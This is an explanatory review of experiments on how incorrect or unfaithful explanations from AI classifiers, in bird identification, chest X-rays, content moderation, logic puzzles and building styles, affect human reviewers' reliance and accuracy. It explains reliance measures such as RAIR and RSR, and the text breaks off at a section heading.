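# How Incorrect Explanations from an AI Classifier Affect Human Reviewers

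## What counts as a wrong explanation and how its effects are measured

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as whether a social media post is offensive, what an X-ray shows, or which species of bird is in a photograph. When mistakes have serious consequences, organisations often let the classifier propose an answer, called a label, and leave the decision to a human reviewer. Many systems also show the reviewer an explanation of why the classifier chose that label, on the theory that a person who sees the reason can tell good labels from bad ones. This depends on the explanation being sound. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* that earlier experiments mostly dealt with wrong labels, and that few considered a right label with a wrong explanation.

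In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed doctors and medical students chest X-rays and a finding suggested by a model. For one patient, the model correctly suggested aspiration, meaning that food or fluid had got into the lungs, but radiologists who checked the accompanying explanations rated their factual accuracy low. Participants who saw those explanations judged the case less accurately than those who saw only the label.

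### The forms an explanation takes

Explanations for image classifiers usually take the form of a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the regions of the picture that supposedly led to the label. Kayser and colleagues made theirs with Grad-CAM, a widely used method that estimates how strongly each area of the image raises the network's score for the chosen label. Explanations for text classifiers can highlight words in the same way. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, coloured four words in each tweet, out of fourteen or fifteen on average, to show why a classifier had marked the tweet as offensive or not.

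An example-based explanation consists of similar past cases. Morrison and colleagues used a program that compared each bird photograph's numerical features with those of the training images and displayed the three closest matches. The reviewer has to work out what the four birds have in common.

Written explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences, such as that a bird has a yellow belly and black stripes on its breast. The software that writes them has usually learned from reasons written by people. The X-ray model of Kayser and colleagues learned from radiology reports, and its inputs include the label it has just predicted. When it predicts pneumonia, it will therefore produce fluent reasons for pneumonia whether or not the patient has it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that training a separate text generator on human explanations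 makes its output convincing but does not guarantee that the output reflects the model's reasoning.

### Three ways to be wrong

An explanation can be false about the case, fail to fit the label, or misreport how the classifier reached the label. Researchers have used "incorrect" for each of these, often without saying how their usage differs from other researchers'.

Kayser and colleagues consider an explanation wrong when it is factually incorrect. Three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 according to how much of its information was clinically correct. An explanation that puts a shadow in the wrong part of the lung would get a lower rating even if the diagnosis was right.

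Morrison and colleagues instead compared the explanation with the label. They checked each written explanation against a Cornell Lab of Ornithology bird guide's description of the species the classifier had named. In one case, the classifier correctly labelled a bird "Cerulean Warbler", but the explanation cited a white belly and a grey head. Cerulean Warblers do not have grey heads, so the explanation counted as incorrect. An example-based explanation counted as incorrect if at least two of its three pictures showed a species other than the one named. In one such case, the classifier correctly named a Nashville Warbler, but the pictures showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart.

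An explanation is unfaithful when it gives a wrong account of how the classifier reached its label. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and they distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Papenmeier and colleagues built unfaithful explanations on purpose by highlighting four random words in each tweet. To confirm that these were less faithful than highlights of the words an attribution method had picked out as decisive, they cut each tweet down to its four highlighted words and ran the classifier again. Their best classifier gave the same label as before for 98% of the tweets with the attribution method's words and 74% with random words. Half the tweets were offensive, so guessing would have matched about half the time. The random highlights were therefore less faithful,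 but they still carried some information about the label, presumably because four words out of fourteen will sometimes include the insult.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that much of the technical literature reserves "correctness" for this last property. They describe two kinds of test. In one, researchers remove or alter the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and check whether the model's output changes. In the other, they plant the decisive feature in artificial data and measure how much the marked region overlaps with it. The two kinds of test can give different results for the same explanation.

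An explanation can be incorrect in one sense and correct in another. In the bird experiment, the classifier mislabeled a Tennessee Warbler as an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three example pictures in its explanation showed Tennessee Warblers. Morrison and colleagues classed the explanation as incorrect because the examples didn't match the label, even though they matched the bird in the photograph. The explanation may also have been reasonably faithful, because the program chose the pictures by the image's extracted features and nobody adjusted them to suit the label. A reviewer who looked closely could have used the examples to find the correct answer.

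The moderation experiment, by contrast, included accurate explanations of an inaccurate classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues trained one classifier on tweets with the labels swapped, so it was right only 3% of the time. The four words highlighted in each tweet still reproduced the classifier's own label for 97% of tweets.

Reviewers can detect some kinds of error but not others. A birdwatcher can see that a bird has no grey head, or that three pictures show three different species. But nobody can tell by looking at a heat map over the beak that it is unfaithful because the network actually used the branch behind the bird. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. People asked to rate faithfulness end up rating plausibility.

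Better decisions also don't prove that an explanation was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make good decisions by accepting the labels whose highlights looked sensible and rejecting the others, even though every highlight was fabricated. The example is deliberately extreme, but any link between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

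Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and small departures may not matter to the reader. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people line graphs with heat maps that overlapped the part that determined a simulated classifier's answer by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and asked them to predict that answer. Predictions were worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heat maps, only some participants predicted well above chance. The task was designed so that participants had no prior knowledge to draw on, and it measured whether they understood the classifier, not whether they accepted its labels. The thresholds are therefore weak evidence about how doctors use heat maps on X-rays.

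### Four combinations of label and explanation

The label and the explanation can each be correct or incorrect, so every case falls into one of four combinations. The table illustrates them with an invented moderation tool, and an explanation counts as correct if the highlighted words fit the label.

| | Explanation correct | Explanation incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | An insulting post gets the label "offensive", with the insult highlighted. The reviewer has good grounds to accept. | The same post gets the same label, with "library" and "Friday" highlighted. The reviewer may reject a correct label. |
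| **Label wrong** | "This heat is killing me" gets the label "offensive", with "killing" highlighted. The reviewer may accept a wrong label. | The same post gets the same label, with "this" and "me" highlighted. The reviewer may suspect an error. |

Kayser and colleagues sort by factual accuracy instead of fit. They call the combinations in the top row convincing and confusing, and those in the bottom row misleading and revealing.

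The choice of definition matters most in the bottom left cell. In the bird experiment, one explanation for a wrong label described a small brown bird with a white eyebrow and a downward-pointing beak. Morrison and colleagues counted this explanation as correct because it fairly describes a Bewick's Wren, the species the classifier had wrongly named. If the photographed bird had lacked a white eyebrow, someone judging factual accuracy would have counted the same explanation as incorrect. Two experiments can therefore report that "correct explanations" misled people about wrong labels even though they showed people different kinds of explanation.

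An incorrect explanation hinders reviewers in the top-row cases but may help them in the bottom-row cases. These effects can cancel out, so an experiment that averages over all cases can miss both.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Experimenters record people's responses in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can ask reviewers what they think of the model, usually with a questionnaire, or check whether the final decision follows the label. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses "trust" only for the attitude and "reliance" only for the behaviour. In its example, a client may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that taking the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but decide that a particular recommendation is a mistake.

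Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425), so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Papenmeier and colleagues also found that participants' reports did not match their behaviour. A drop in trust is therefore weak evidence that bad explanations will lead people to override more labels, and steady trust does not reliably show that decisions are safe.

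Reliance, in turn, differs from the quality of the decision. Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels and is right in seven of ten cases, and a reviewer follows seven of its labels and overrides three. The reviewer gets all ten decisions right if the three overridden labels were wrong, but only four if they were correct, so accuracy can be 100% or 40% with the same amount of reliance. Schoeffer and colleagues base their account on this distinction, and argue that a study reporting only reliance, or only accuracy, can make quite different effects look alike.

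### Counting the errors

Reviewers over-rely on the classifier when they follow a wrong label and under-rely on it when they reject a correct one. Schemmer and colleagues point out that simple counts of these errors can't show whether the label influenced the reviewer, since a reviewer whose final decision agrees with the label may have been persuaded by it or may have held that view already. They therefore ask reviewers for an answer before showing them the label and explanation, and for a final answer afterward.

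They then discard the cases where the first answer already matched the label, because agreement throughout reveals nothing about who relied on whom. Two measures cover the disagreements in which one side was right:

RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases where the reviewer was first wrong, the label was right and the reviewer switched to it ÷ all cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the label was right

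RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases where the reviewer was first right, the label was wrong and the reviewer kept the first answer ÷ all cases where the reviewer was first right and the label was wrong

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reviewer scores 1 on each. A reviewer who always adopts the system's label has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never does has the reverse. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) presents these measures alongside the switch fraction, the share of all initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. The switch fraction rises with each switch, whether the system's answer is right or wrong.

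Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the classifier's label, and others also saw the words that had influenced it. With highlights, RAIR rose from about 30% to 39%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR hardly changed (72% and 69%), and neither did trust (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the change in RAIR. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations by features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation, though the intervals around both differences were wide. Morrison and colleagues extended the scheme by calculating RAIR and RSR separately for correct and incorrect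 explanations.

Not every experiment allows these calculations. Kayser and colleagues did not collect an answer before showing the label, so they report only accuracy and agreement. Schoeffer and colleagues defend such designs, arguing that reviewers in ordinary work seldom answer before seeing the label, and that people who do may stick to their first guess. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed standard for which measures to use. Thirteen reported over-reliance, ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Definitions of over-reliance also differ. Under the older convention, a reviewer has over-relied if their first answer was wrong and they kept it after seeing the same wrong label. Schemmer and colleagues would exclude that case because the label did not change the reviewer's answer.

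An invented example shows what the two measures add up to. A moderation tool labels 60 posts, 40 of them correctly, and a reviewer working alone gets half of each group right. That leaves 20 posts where the reviewer is first wrong and the label right, and 10 where the reviewer is first right and the label wrong. Suppose that incorrect explanations make the reviewer warier of every label, good or bad:

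| Explanations | RAIR | Errors on the 20 correctly labelled posts | RSR | Errors on the 10 wrongly labelled posts | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.75 | 5 | 0.40 | 6 | 11 |
| Incorrect | 0.50 | 10 | 0.60 | 4 | 14 |

The incorrect explanations add five errors on the correctly labelled posts and remove two on the others, a net increase of three. The net effect depends on how many posts of each kind there are. For example, a better reviewer, who is right 80% of the time alone, might check 1,000 posts and show the same shifts in RAIR and RSR. If the tool is right on 90% of the posts, it could correct the reviewer on 180 and mislead the reviewer on 80, and incorrect explanations would add 29 errors. If the tool is right on 70%, it could correct the reviewer on 140 and mislead the reviewer on 240, and the same explanations would remove 13 errors. The added and removed errors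 would balance if the tool were right on about 76% of the posts.

This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer does equally well whether the label is right or wrong, though cases that are hard for classifiers tend to be hard for people too. It also assumes that the two measures stay the same as the tool improves, but Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on highly capable systems and under-rely on weaker ones. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to be careful with accuracy figures from experiments, which often contain far more wrong labels than a working system would produce. The hotel-review classifier was right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that half its labels were wrong. Morrison and colleagues likewise showed each participant six correct and six incorrect labels. In samples like these, any benefit from making people suspicious of wrong labels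 raises overall accuracy more than it would in daily use.

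## Bird identification with correct and incorrect explanations

Morrison and colleagues designed their bird experiment (preprint 2023, final version 2024) to separate the effect of a wrong explanation from that of a wrong label. They chose birds partly because birdwatchers range from beginners to professionals and are easier to recruit than radiologists.

The researchers recruited participants through birding and conservation forums, Audubon Society mailing lists and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. On Prolific, they looked for people who work with nature or animals. The 136 people who finished the study first took a test with six birds. Three were species that most beginners know, such as the Downy Woodpecker, and three were hard, such as the female Hooded Warbler, which looks very different from the male. The researchers then used a clustering program to split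 the participants, based only on their scores on this short test, into 83 "experts", who averaged 84%, and 53 "non-experts", who averaged 39%.

Each participant then identified twelve birds. For each one, they named the species from the photograph alone, clicked a button to see the classifier's label and explanation, and answered again. There were three birds for each combination of right or wrong label and correct or incorrect explanation, shown in random order. Sixty-nine people (41 experts and 28 non-experts) got written explanations throughout, and 67 (42 experts and 25 non-experts) got example images.

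### How the researchers sorted the explanations

The photographs came from a standard collection covering 200 species. Morrison and colleagues kept five groups with many similar-looking members: warblers, wrens, swallows, sparrows, and finches and grosbeaks. The classifier correctly labelled 1,609 (86%) of the 1,864 test photographs in these groups. Several researchers separately judged whether the explanations for a subset of the photographs fitted the label. They discussed the doubtful cases and dropped those they couldn't agree on. The final set had ten examples for each combination and format, drawn from 66 photographs of 43 species.

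A sentence counted as incorrect if it had one wrong detail, such as the Cerulean Warbler's grey head, but a set of pictures counted as incorrect only if at least two showed the wrong species. The Nashville Warbler's set had three. An incorrect set of pictures was therefore mostly or entirely wrong, while an incorrect sentence could be half right.

The correct sentences were often not very useful either. Morrison and colleagues concede that many were short and general enough to fit several species, perhaps because the software had learned from descriptions by crowd workers, not ornithologists. One wrong label, "American Goldfinch", came with a correct explanation that mentioned a small yellow bird with black and white wings and a small beak. A correct and an incorrect sentence could differ by a single colour, but classifying explanations only as correct or incorrect treats that error the same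 as three pictures of unrelated birds. Morrison and colleagues recommend that later studies grade explanations on a scale.

### Effects on right and wrong labels

Incorrect pictures harmed non-experts' decisions mainly when the AI's label was right. Non-experts who had first given a wrong answer switched to the right label less often with incorrect pictures than with correct ones (RAIR was 0.26 lower, p = 0.01).

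Experts also followed right labels less often when the pictures were incorrect, by 0.16, but the evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.10). The effect was larger for wrong labels. When the label was wrong, experts who had first named the bird correctly kept their answer 57% of the time with incorrect pictures and 29% of the time with correct ones. "Correct" pictures for a wrong label are three photographs of the wrong species that the classifier named. One sentence in the published article reverses this result, stating that correct explanations helped participants override wrong labels, but the RSR figures and the regression coefficient both show that incorrect ones did.

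With written explanations, none of the corresponding differences was statistically significant.

| Group and format | RAIR with incorrect explanations, compared with correct | RSR with incorrect explanations, compared with correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, pictures | 0.26 lower (p = 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Experts, pictures | 0.16 lower (p = 0.10) | 0.28 higher (p < 0.01) |
| Non-experts, sentences | 0.03 lower (p = 0.68) | No significant difference |
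| Experts, sentences | About 0.06, direction unclear | 0.09 lower (p = 0.41) |

The entry for experts is uncertain because the sources conflict. The preprint's text and figure appear to disagree about whether experts followed right labels more or less often when the sentence was correct. The published article claims that they did so more often when the picture was correct, but makes no such claim for sentences. *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a workshop summary of the written half of the experiment by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, claims the same effect for sentences. The regression in the published article suggests the opposite. For experts reading neutrally worded sentences, the coefficient for correctness (0.57) and its interaction with expertise (−1.00) add up to −0.43, which would mean that correct sentences made experts slightly less likely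 to adopt a right label. But the same sum for pictures is about zero, although the reported averages differ by 0.16, so the coefficients are a poor guide to the averages. The direction remains unsettled, but the next calculation shows that the difference is small.

### Deception of reliance

Morrison and colleagues propose a single number for how much the correctness of explanations changes people's behaviour, which they call deception of reliance (DoR). They first subtract the score with incorrect explanations from the score with correct ones, for each of the two measures:

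DoR(RAIR) = RAIR with correct explanations − RAIR with incorrect explanations

DoR(RSR) = RSR with correct explanations − RSR with incorrect explanations

A positive result means that incorrect explanations misled people more, and a negative result means that correct explanations did. They then treat the two differences as the sides of a right-angled triangle and take the length of the long side:

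DoR = √(DoR(RAIR)² + DoR(RSR)²)

For experts who saw pictures, DoR(RAIR) is 0.16 and DoR(RSR) is 0.29 − 0.57 = −0.28, so the combined figure is √(0.0256 + 0.0784), or about 0.32. It is 0.26 for non-experts with pictures, 0.11 for experts with sentences and 0.06 for non-experts with sentences. The RAIR difference for experts with sentences is missing, but its size can be calculated from their combined figure of 0.11 and RSR difference of 0.09. It is √(0.0121 − 0.0081), or about 0.06. The calculation doesn't show whether the difference is positive or negative, because squaring removes the sign.

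A more general weakness is that the combined figure drops the signs of the two differences, so it counts help as well as harm. By this figure, pictures deceived experts more than non-experts (0.32 against 0.26), but most of the experts' 0.32 comes from wrong labels, where incorrect pictures helped them, while the non-experts' 0.26 is almost entirely harm. The combined figure also can't fall below zero, so chance variation alone will make it positive, and this may fully account for the 0.11 and 0.06 for sentences. The two differences are more informative separately.

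### Accuracy with and without the classifier

Participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones in every group. The first-answer accuracies below are the published final accuracies minus the published improvements.

| Group and format | First answer correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, pictures | 8.3% | 43.0% |
| Non-experts, sentences | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Experts, pictures | 45.8% | 55.4% |
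| Experts, sentences | 48.2% | 56.9% |

The classifier's accuracy was 50% by design. Experts working with the classifier therefore did better than either did alone, which researchers call complementary team performance. They still outperformed the classifier when the explanations were incorrect. However, Morrison and colleagues tested whether experts differed significantly from non-experts, not whether experts differed significantly from the classifier's 50%.

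That mark was also artificially low, because someone who accepted every label on the full set of photographs from these bird families would have been right 86% of the time. To beat that, experts would have had to catch some of the rare wrong labels while rejecting hardly any right ones, and the RAIR figures show that they did reject right ones. However, Morrison and colleagues withheld the location and habitat, which experts usually have and which birders rely on to tell similar species apart.

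Non-experts could rarely name the species themselves, so their accuracy depended on whether they accepted the correct labels. Accepting every label would have given them 50%. With correct explanations they scored close to that, at 49.3% for pictures and 48.8% for sentences. With incorrect explanations they fell to 36.7% and 42.9%. The 12.6 percentage point drop for pictures is the experiment's clearest evidence that an incorrect explanation can keep people from accepting a correct label.

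As with the invented moderation tool, the overall effect of incorrect pictures on experts depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose experts' first answers are right 46% of the time, whether the label is right or wrong. If half the labels on 1,000 birds were wrong, the reported differences imply that replacing correct pictures with incorrect ones would lead experts to give about 43 fewer right answers on correctly labelled birds and about 64 more on mislabelled ones. If 86% of the labels were right, they would give about 75 fewer and about 18 more, respectively. The 46% assumption probably makes the incorrect pictures look better than they are, since experts may have fewer right first answers to keep on birds the classifier mislabels.

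The team behind a wildlife identification tool told Morrison and colleagues informally that junior biologists match animals with the AI's help, then ask a senior colleague to check the result to guard against errors. The experiment gives this arrangement some support, because experts resisted wrong labels more often than non-experts in both formats. But the senior colleague would need to see the photograph before the explanation, because three matching pictures of the wrong species led even experts to give up correct answers.

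### Mixed pictures as a warning sign

Morrison and colleagues suggest that people reacted to differences among the pictures. The display did not name the species shown, but even a beginner could see when the pictures differed. Three similar pictures make an identification look more confident than three different ones do. Participants' comments fit this account, including one from a participant who wanted confident wording only "when all of the reference pictures match up".

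Errors are harder to see in a sentence than in a picture. For example, "a white belly and a grey head" is an incorrect description of a Cerulean Warbler, but it reads as smoothly as a correct one. Readers can compare it with the photograph, but they may need to know the species to find the error, and non-experts usually don't. This would explain why incorrect pictures changed non-experts' decisions but incorrect sentences barely did.

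However, a mixture of species in the pictures was a poor sign that the label was wrong. The incorrect explanations showed a mixture beside 90% of the right labels they accompanied but only 40% of the wrong ones, and the correct explanations always showed a single species. On average, a participant would therefore have seen mixed pictures beside about 2.7 right labels and 1.2 wrong ones, so about 69% of the labels with mixed pictures were right. These proportions reflect the examples that the researchers selected, and mixed pictures might well be a better sign of error in ordinary use.

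Mixed pictures also cannot fully explain how experts responded to wrong labels. In the remaining 60% of the wrong-label cases with incorrect explanations, the three pictures all showed the same species, but not the one named in the label. Sometimes it was the right species, as when the classifier called a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler. An expert who had already answered "Tennessee Warbler" would have seen three pictures supporting that answer. Experts may therefore have rejected some wrong labels because the pictures supported the right answer, rather than because they suspected the classifier was wrong.

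*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that example-based explanations also led to better decisions than feature-based explanations, which increased over-reliance. It attributes the difference to how people use their intuition to override a prediction. In the bird experiment, however, the same intuition led people to override correct labels when the classifier had found poor matches for the bird.

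Morrison and colleagues conclude that example images deceive people more than sentences do, but they warn against comparing the formats directly. The warning is sounder than the conclusion, because the formats carried different information and a set of pictures had to meet a stricter standard to count as incorrect. The experiment doesn't show whether people would react as strongly if only one picture showed the wrong bird, or as weakly if everything in the sentence were wrong.

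### Different birds and few answers

Differences between the photographs could also explain the results. The researchers sorted explanations that the software had already produced, rather than showing the same photograph with a correct explanation to some people and an incorrect one to others. The correct and incorrect explanations therefore mostly belonged to different photographs. This matters a great deal for explanations that use example images. When the three closest matches to a bird all belong to the species that the classifier wrongly named, the bird probably looks a lot like that species, and the wrong label would be tempting even without the examples. Likewise, if the closest matches to a correctly labelled bird are all other species, the photograph may be unusual, and the right label may be hard to believe.

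Every participant saw an explanation, so there was no label-only group to show how much of the difference was due to the birds. The gap between 0.57 and 0.29 is therefore good evidence that experts treated the two sets of cases differently, but weaker evidence that the explanations caused the difference. Showing the same photograph and label with different explanations would show whether they did.

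There were also few usable answers. Each person saw only three birds in each combination, and RAIR and RSR are calculated from only some of those answers. The 42 experts who saw pictures made 126 judgments in each combination. If about 46% of their initial answers were correct, each of their two RSR figures is based on roughly 58 answers about only ten photographs.

RSR can barely be measured for non-experts. Only 21 of the 336 first answers from the 28 who read sentences were right. RSR uses only the right first answers to birds with wrong labels, which may have been about ten, divided between correct and incorrect explanations. Several of the regression's coefficients for this format are between 13 and 17 in size, with standard errors of 592, which typically happens when one of the outcomes almost never occurs. The lack of a significant difference in non-experts' RSR is therefore very little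 evidence either way on whether incorrect explanations help them resist wrong labels.

### The effect of tone

Morrison and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. Assertive explanations used "definitely" and "clearly", tentative ones used "might be" and "appears to be", and neutral ones gave only the label and the reason. Example images came with a sentence that used the same wording. Each participant saw four birds per tone, one for each combination of label and explanation.

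Tone had no detectable effect on whether people adopted right labels or resisted wrong ones, in either format. The p-values for its direct effect ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. In an experiment by Calisto and colleagues, cited in the bird study, the assertiveness of explanations did affect radiologists working on mammograms.

The null result does not rule out sizable effects of tone. For people reading sentences, the 95% interval for one interaction between tone and correctness runs from −0.70 to 1.61 in log odds. The effect of a correct sentence on the odds of switching to a right label could therefore have been anywhere from half to five times as large with tentative wording as with neutral wording. The experiment had too few birds per tone to estimate this more precisely.

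Tone also didn't indicate whether a label was correct. "Definitely" appeared as often with wrong species as with right ones, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it. Asked afterward which tone they preferred and when, 31 of the 136 participants wanted it to match the classifier's confidence in the particular label, while only ten wanted it to suit their own confidence or knowledge. One participant objected that assertive explanations had accompanied incorrect identifications and could mislead users. The experiment didn't test wording that matches the classifier's confidence, and people might have good reason to pay attention to such wording.

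### Verbal and visual thinkers

In a follow-up paper, *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) examine whether the effect of an incorrect explanation depends on how people prefer to take in information. They draw on a theory that some people think mainly in words and others mainly in images. They reasoned that verbal thinkers might struggle to interpret example pictures, and so might not notice when the pictures are wrong. They report that cognitive style affected decisions in the different explanation formats, and that incorrect explanations affected both reliance and accuracy.

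The follow-up almost certainly uses the same 136 people. The two papers have the same six authors, number of participants and funding grant. In both, participants took a six-bird quiz and then identified twelve birds, three in each combination, with either sentences or example images. The sample screen in both papers shows a Magnolia Warbler. The caption to the 2025 paper's diagram of hypotheses also mentions assertiveness, which the earlier paper studied but which is not among the later paper's hypotheses. This isn't proof, but it is reason enough to treat the later paper as a further analysis of the same experiment, which means the papers' agreement about incorrect explanations is not a replication.

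The later analysis improves on the earlier one in one respect, its use of mixed-effects regressions, which can account for each person giving several answers. Spitzer and colleagues also set out to test whether the format itself changes reliance and accuracy, a comparison the earlier paper had advised against. But better statistics can't remove the differences between the birds or between the standards for sentences and pictures.

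Dividing the non-experts by cognitive style makes the groups even smaller. If they were evenly split between verbal and visual thinkers, each format would have only about thirteen of each. That may be enough to detect a large change in how often they accept right labels, which they had many chances to do, but it is far too few to tell whether verbal or visual thinkers are better at keeping a right answer.

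## Correct answers with wrong reasons in logic puzzles and building styles

The bird experiment had no label-only group, so it could not show whether incorrect explanations made decisions worse or just failed to improve them. Two further experiments focused on right answers with wrong reasons, one using logic puzzles and the other photographs of buildings. Only the building experiment had a label-only group. It also retested participants after removing the AI.

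### Logic puzzles with misleading reasons

In *Explanations Considered Harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 19 fairly hard puzzles to 22 students from a master's programme in artificial intelligence. The puzzles were of the kind used in intelligence tests, including anagrams, number patterns and deductions. Students typed each puzzle, or uploaded a picture of it, into what looked like ChatGPT, but the researchers had prepared all the replies in advance. Each reply gave an answer and a reason. The student then chose one of four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

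Thirteen of the 19 answers were right. Seven of these came with a sound reason and six with a misleading one. All six wrong answers came with misleading reasons.

A reason can mislead because it doesn't fit the answer, or because it fits the answer but is irrelevant to the case. Cabitza and colleagues used the second kind. In one puzzle, the AI correctly discarded the word "flowers" from a list and explained that the remaining words were colours. The real reason was that they were all names of flowers. Some flower names, such as "violet", are also colours, so this kind of explanation can easily seem right.

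When the AI's answer was right, students did much better if its reasons were sound than if they were misleading (p < .001). Cabitza and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't state them as percentages. They report a "common language" effect size of 0.79, which means that a randomly drawn score from the puzzles with sound reasons will be higher than one from the puzzles with misleading reasons about 79% of the time.

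As in the bird experiment, the sound and misleading reasons accompanied different cases. Cabitza and colleagues report that the puzzles with misleading reasons were easier, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. The order of the puzzles is a bigger concern. To build trust, the researchers put nine of the AI's right answers at the start, which left four right answers and six wrong ones for the last ten puzzles. Up to four of the six right answers with misleading reasons could have been among those ten, and students may have rejected them partly because the AI had begun to make mistakes.

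Misleading reasons also hurt weak students more than strong ones (p = .04). However, the comparison is between the top and bottom quarters of the class, about five or six people each. The researchers also sorted students by their accuracy in the same experiment, so students who were badly confused by the misleading reasons were more likely to be placed in the bottom quarter. The bird experiment, which measured expertise beforehand, is better evidence that novices are more vulnerable when the label is right.

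### The white box paradox and the halo effect

A black box is a system whose workings users can't see, and explanations are supposed to make it transparent, or "white". Cabitza and colleagues use "white box paradox" for cases where an explanation persuades someone to accept a wrong answer. They call the opposite error, rejecting a right answer because of a bad explanation, the "XAI halo effect" (XAI is short for explainable AI). They use "explainability paradox" to cover both.

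Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto Cabitza co-wrote on open problems in the field, associates both errors with the white box paradox. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes a halo effect that works in both directions, so a good explanation improves people's opinion of a model and a bad one lowers it. This is closer to the term's meaning in psychology, where people let one trait of a person or thing influence how they judge its other traits. On this reading, both errors come from the same habit of judging an answer by the reason given for it.

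That habit was sensible in the puzzle experiment. All seven answers with sound reasons were right, but only six of the twelve with misleading reasons were. A student who could spot a misleading reason had good grounds to doubt the answer, even though doubt led to mistakes on the six puzzles the researchers analysed. The experiment provides little evidence about the white box paradox, because no wrong answer came with a sound reason for comparison.

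Cabitza and colleagues give two accounts of the students' mistakes that are hard to reconcile. They define the halo effect as a bad reason making people suspicious of a good answer, but they also suggest that students were satisfied with the misleading reasons and so didn't check the answers. A student who accepted a right answer without checking it would have got the puzzle right. Students who got it wrong must have chosen a different option, either because the reason made them suspicious or because following it led them to another answer. For example, someone convinced that the flower puzzle was about colours might have discarded a flower that isn't a colour.

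The claim that students were satisfied is based on their confidence ratings, which are weak evidence for it. Confidence was not significantly lower with misleading reasons (p = .086), but 22 students are too few to rule out a real drop. The ratings were also about the student's final answer, not the AI's explanation, so a student who recognized a bad reason and chose another option could have felt just as confident.

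A further analysis suggests that students held on to their initial decisions more when the reasons were misleading, which fits wariness better. This evidence is also weak, because Cabitza and colleagues call the difference significant in one sentence and the resulting harm not significant in the next, and their description of the procedure doesn't include collecting an answer before the AI's reply.

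They recommend that systems withhold explanations when the AI isn't confident in its answer. This could block some persuasive explanations of wrong answers, but it wouldn't block bad explanations of right answers the AI is confident in.

### Building styles explained by GPT-4o

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) asked 160 people in the United States to classify buildings in photographs as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers chose a subject most people know little about, and began by describing each style. Art Nouveau has curving, organic lines; Art Deco has angular lines that point upward; and Georgian buildings are symmetrical, often with a fan-shaped window above the door.

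Participants first classified six buildings on their own. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups of 40, and each group classified twelve more buildings. One group had no AI, one saw the AI's label, one saw the label with a correct explanation, and one saw the label with an incorrect explanation. The label was always right. Participants could reopen the style descriptions during this stage. Finally, all groups classified six new buildings without help and described each style in their own words. The session took about 15 minutes.

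GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, produced the labels and explanations. For the incorrect explanations, the researchers told it to classify the building and then give a misleading reason that used real elements of the picture. An Art Nouveau building might come with a description of features typical of Art Deco. Participants had to know which style the features belonged to in order to reject such an explanation, since the features did appear in the photograph.

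These explanations didn't fit the answer, unlike the wrong explanations in the puzzle experiment. They may also differ from a language model's accidental mistakes, because a model that isn't trying to mislead will usually give reasons that at least sound as if they support its label, as in the flower puzzle.

The table gives the results in percentages. The "before" column is the published later accuracy minus the published change.

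| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy during help | Accuracy afterwards, without help | Score for own account of the styles | Trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 | 46.3 |
| Label only | 51.7 | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 44.7 |
| Label and correct explanation | 58.8 | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 | 48.8 |
| Label and incorrect explanation | 52.1 | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 | 47.1 |

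### A lost benefit or an added harm

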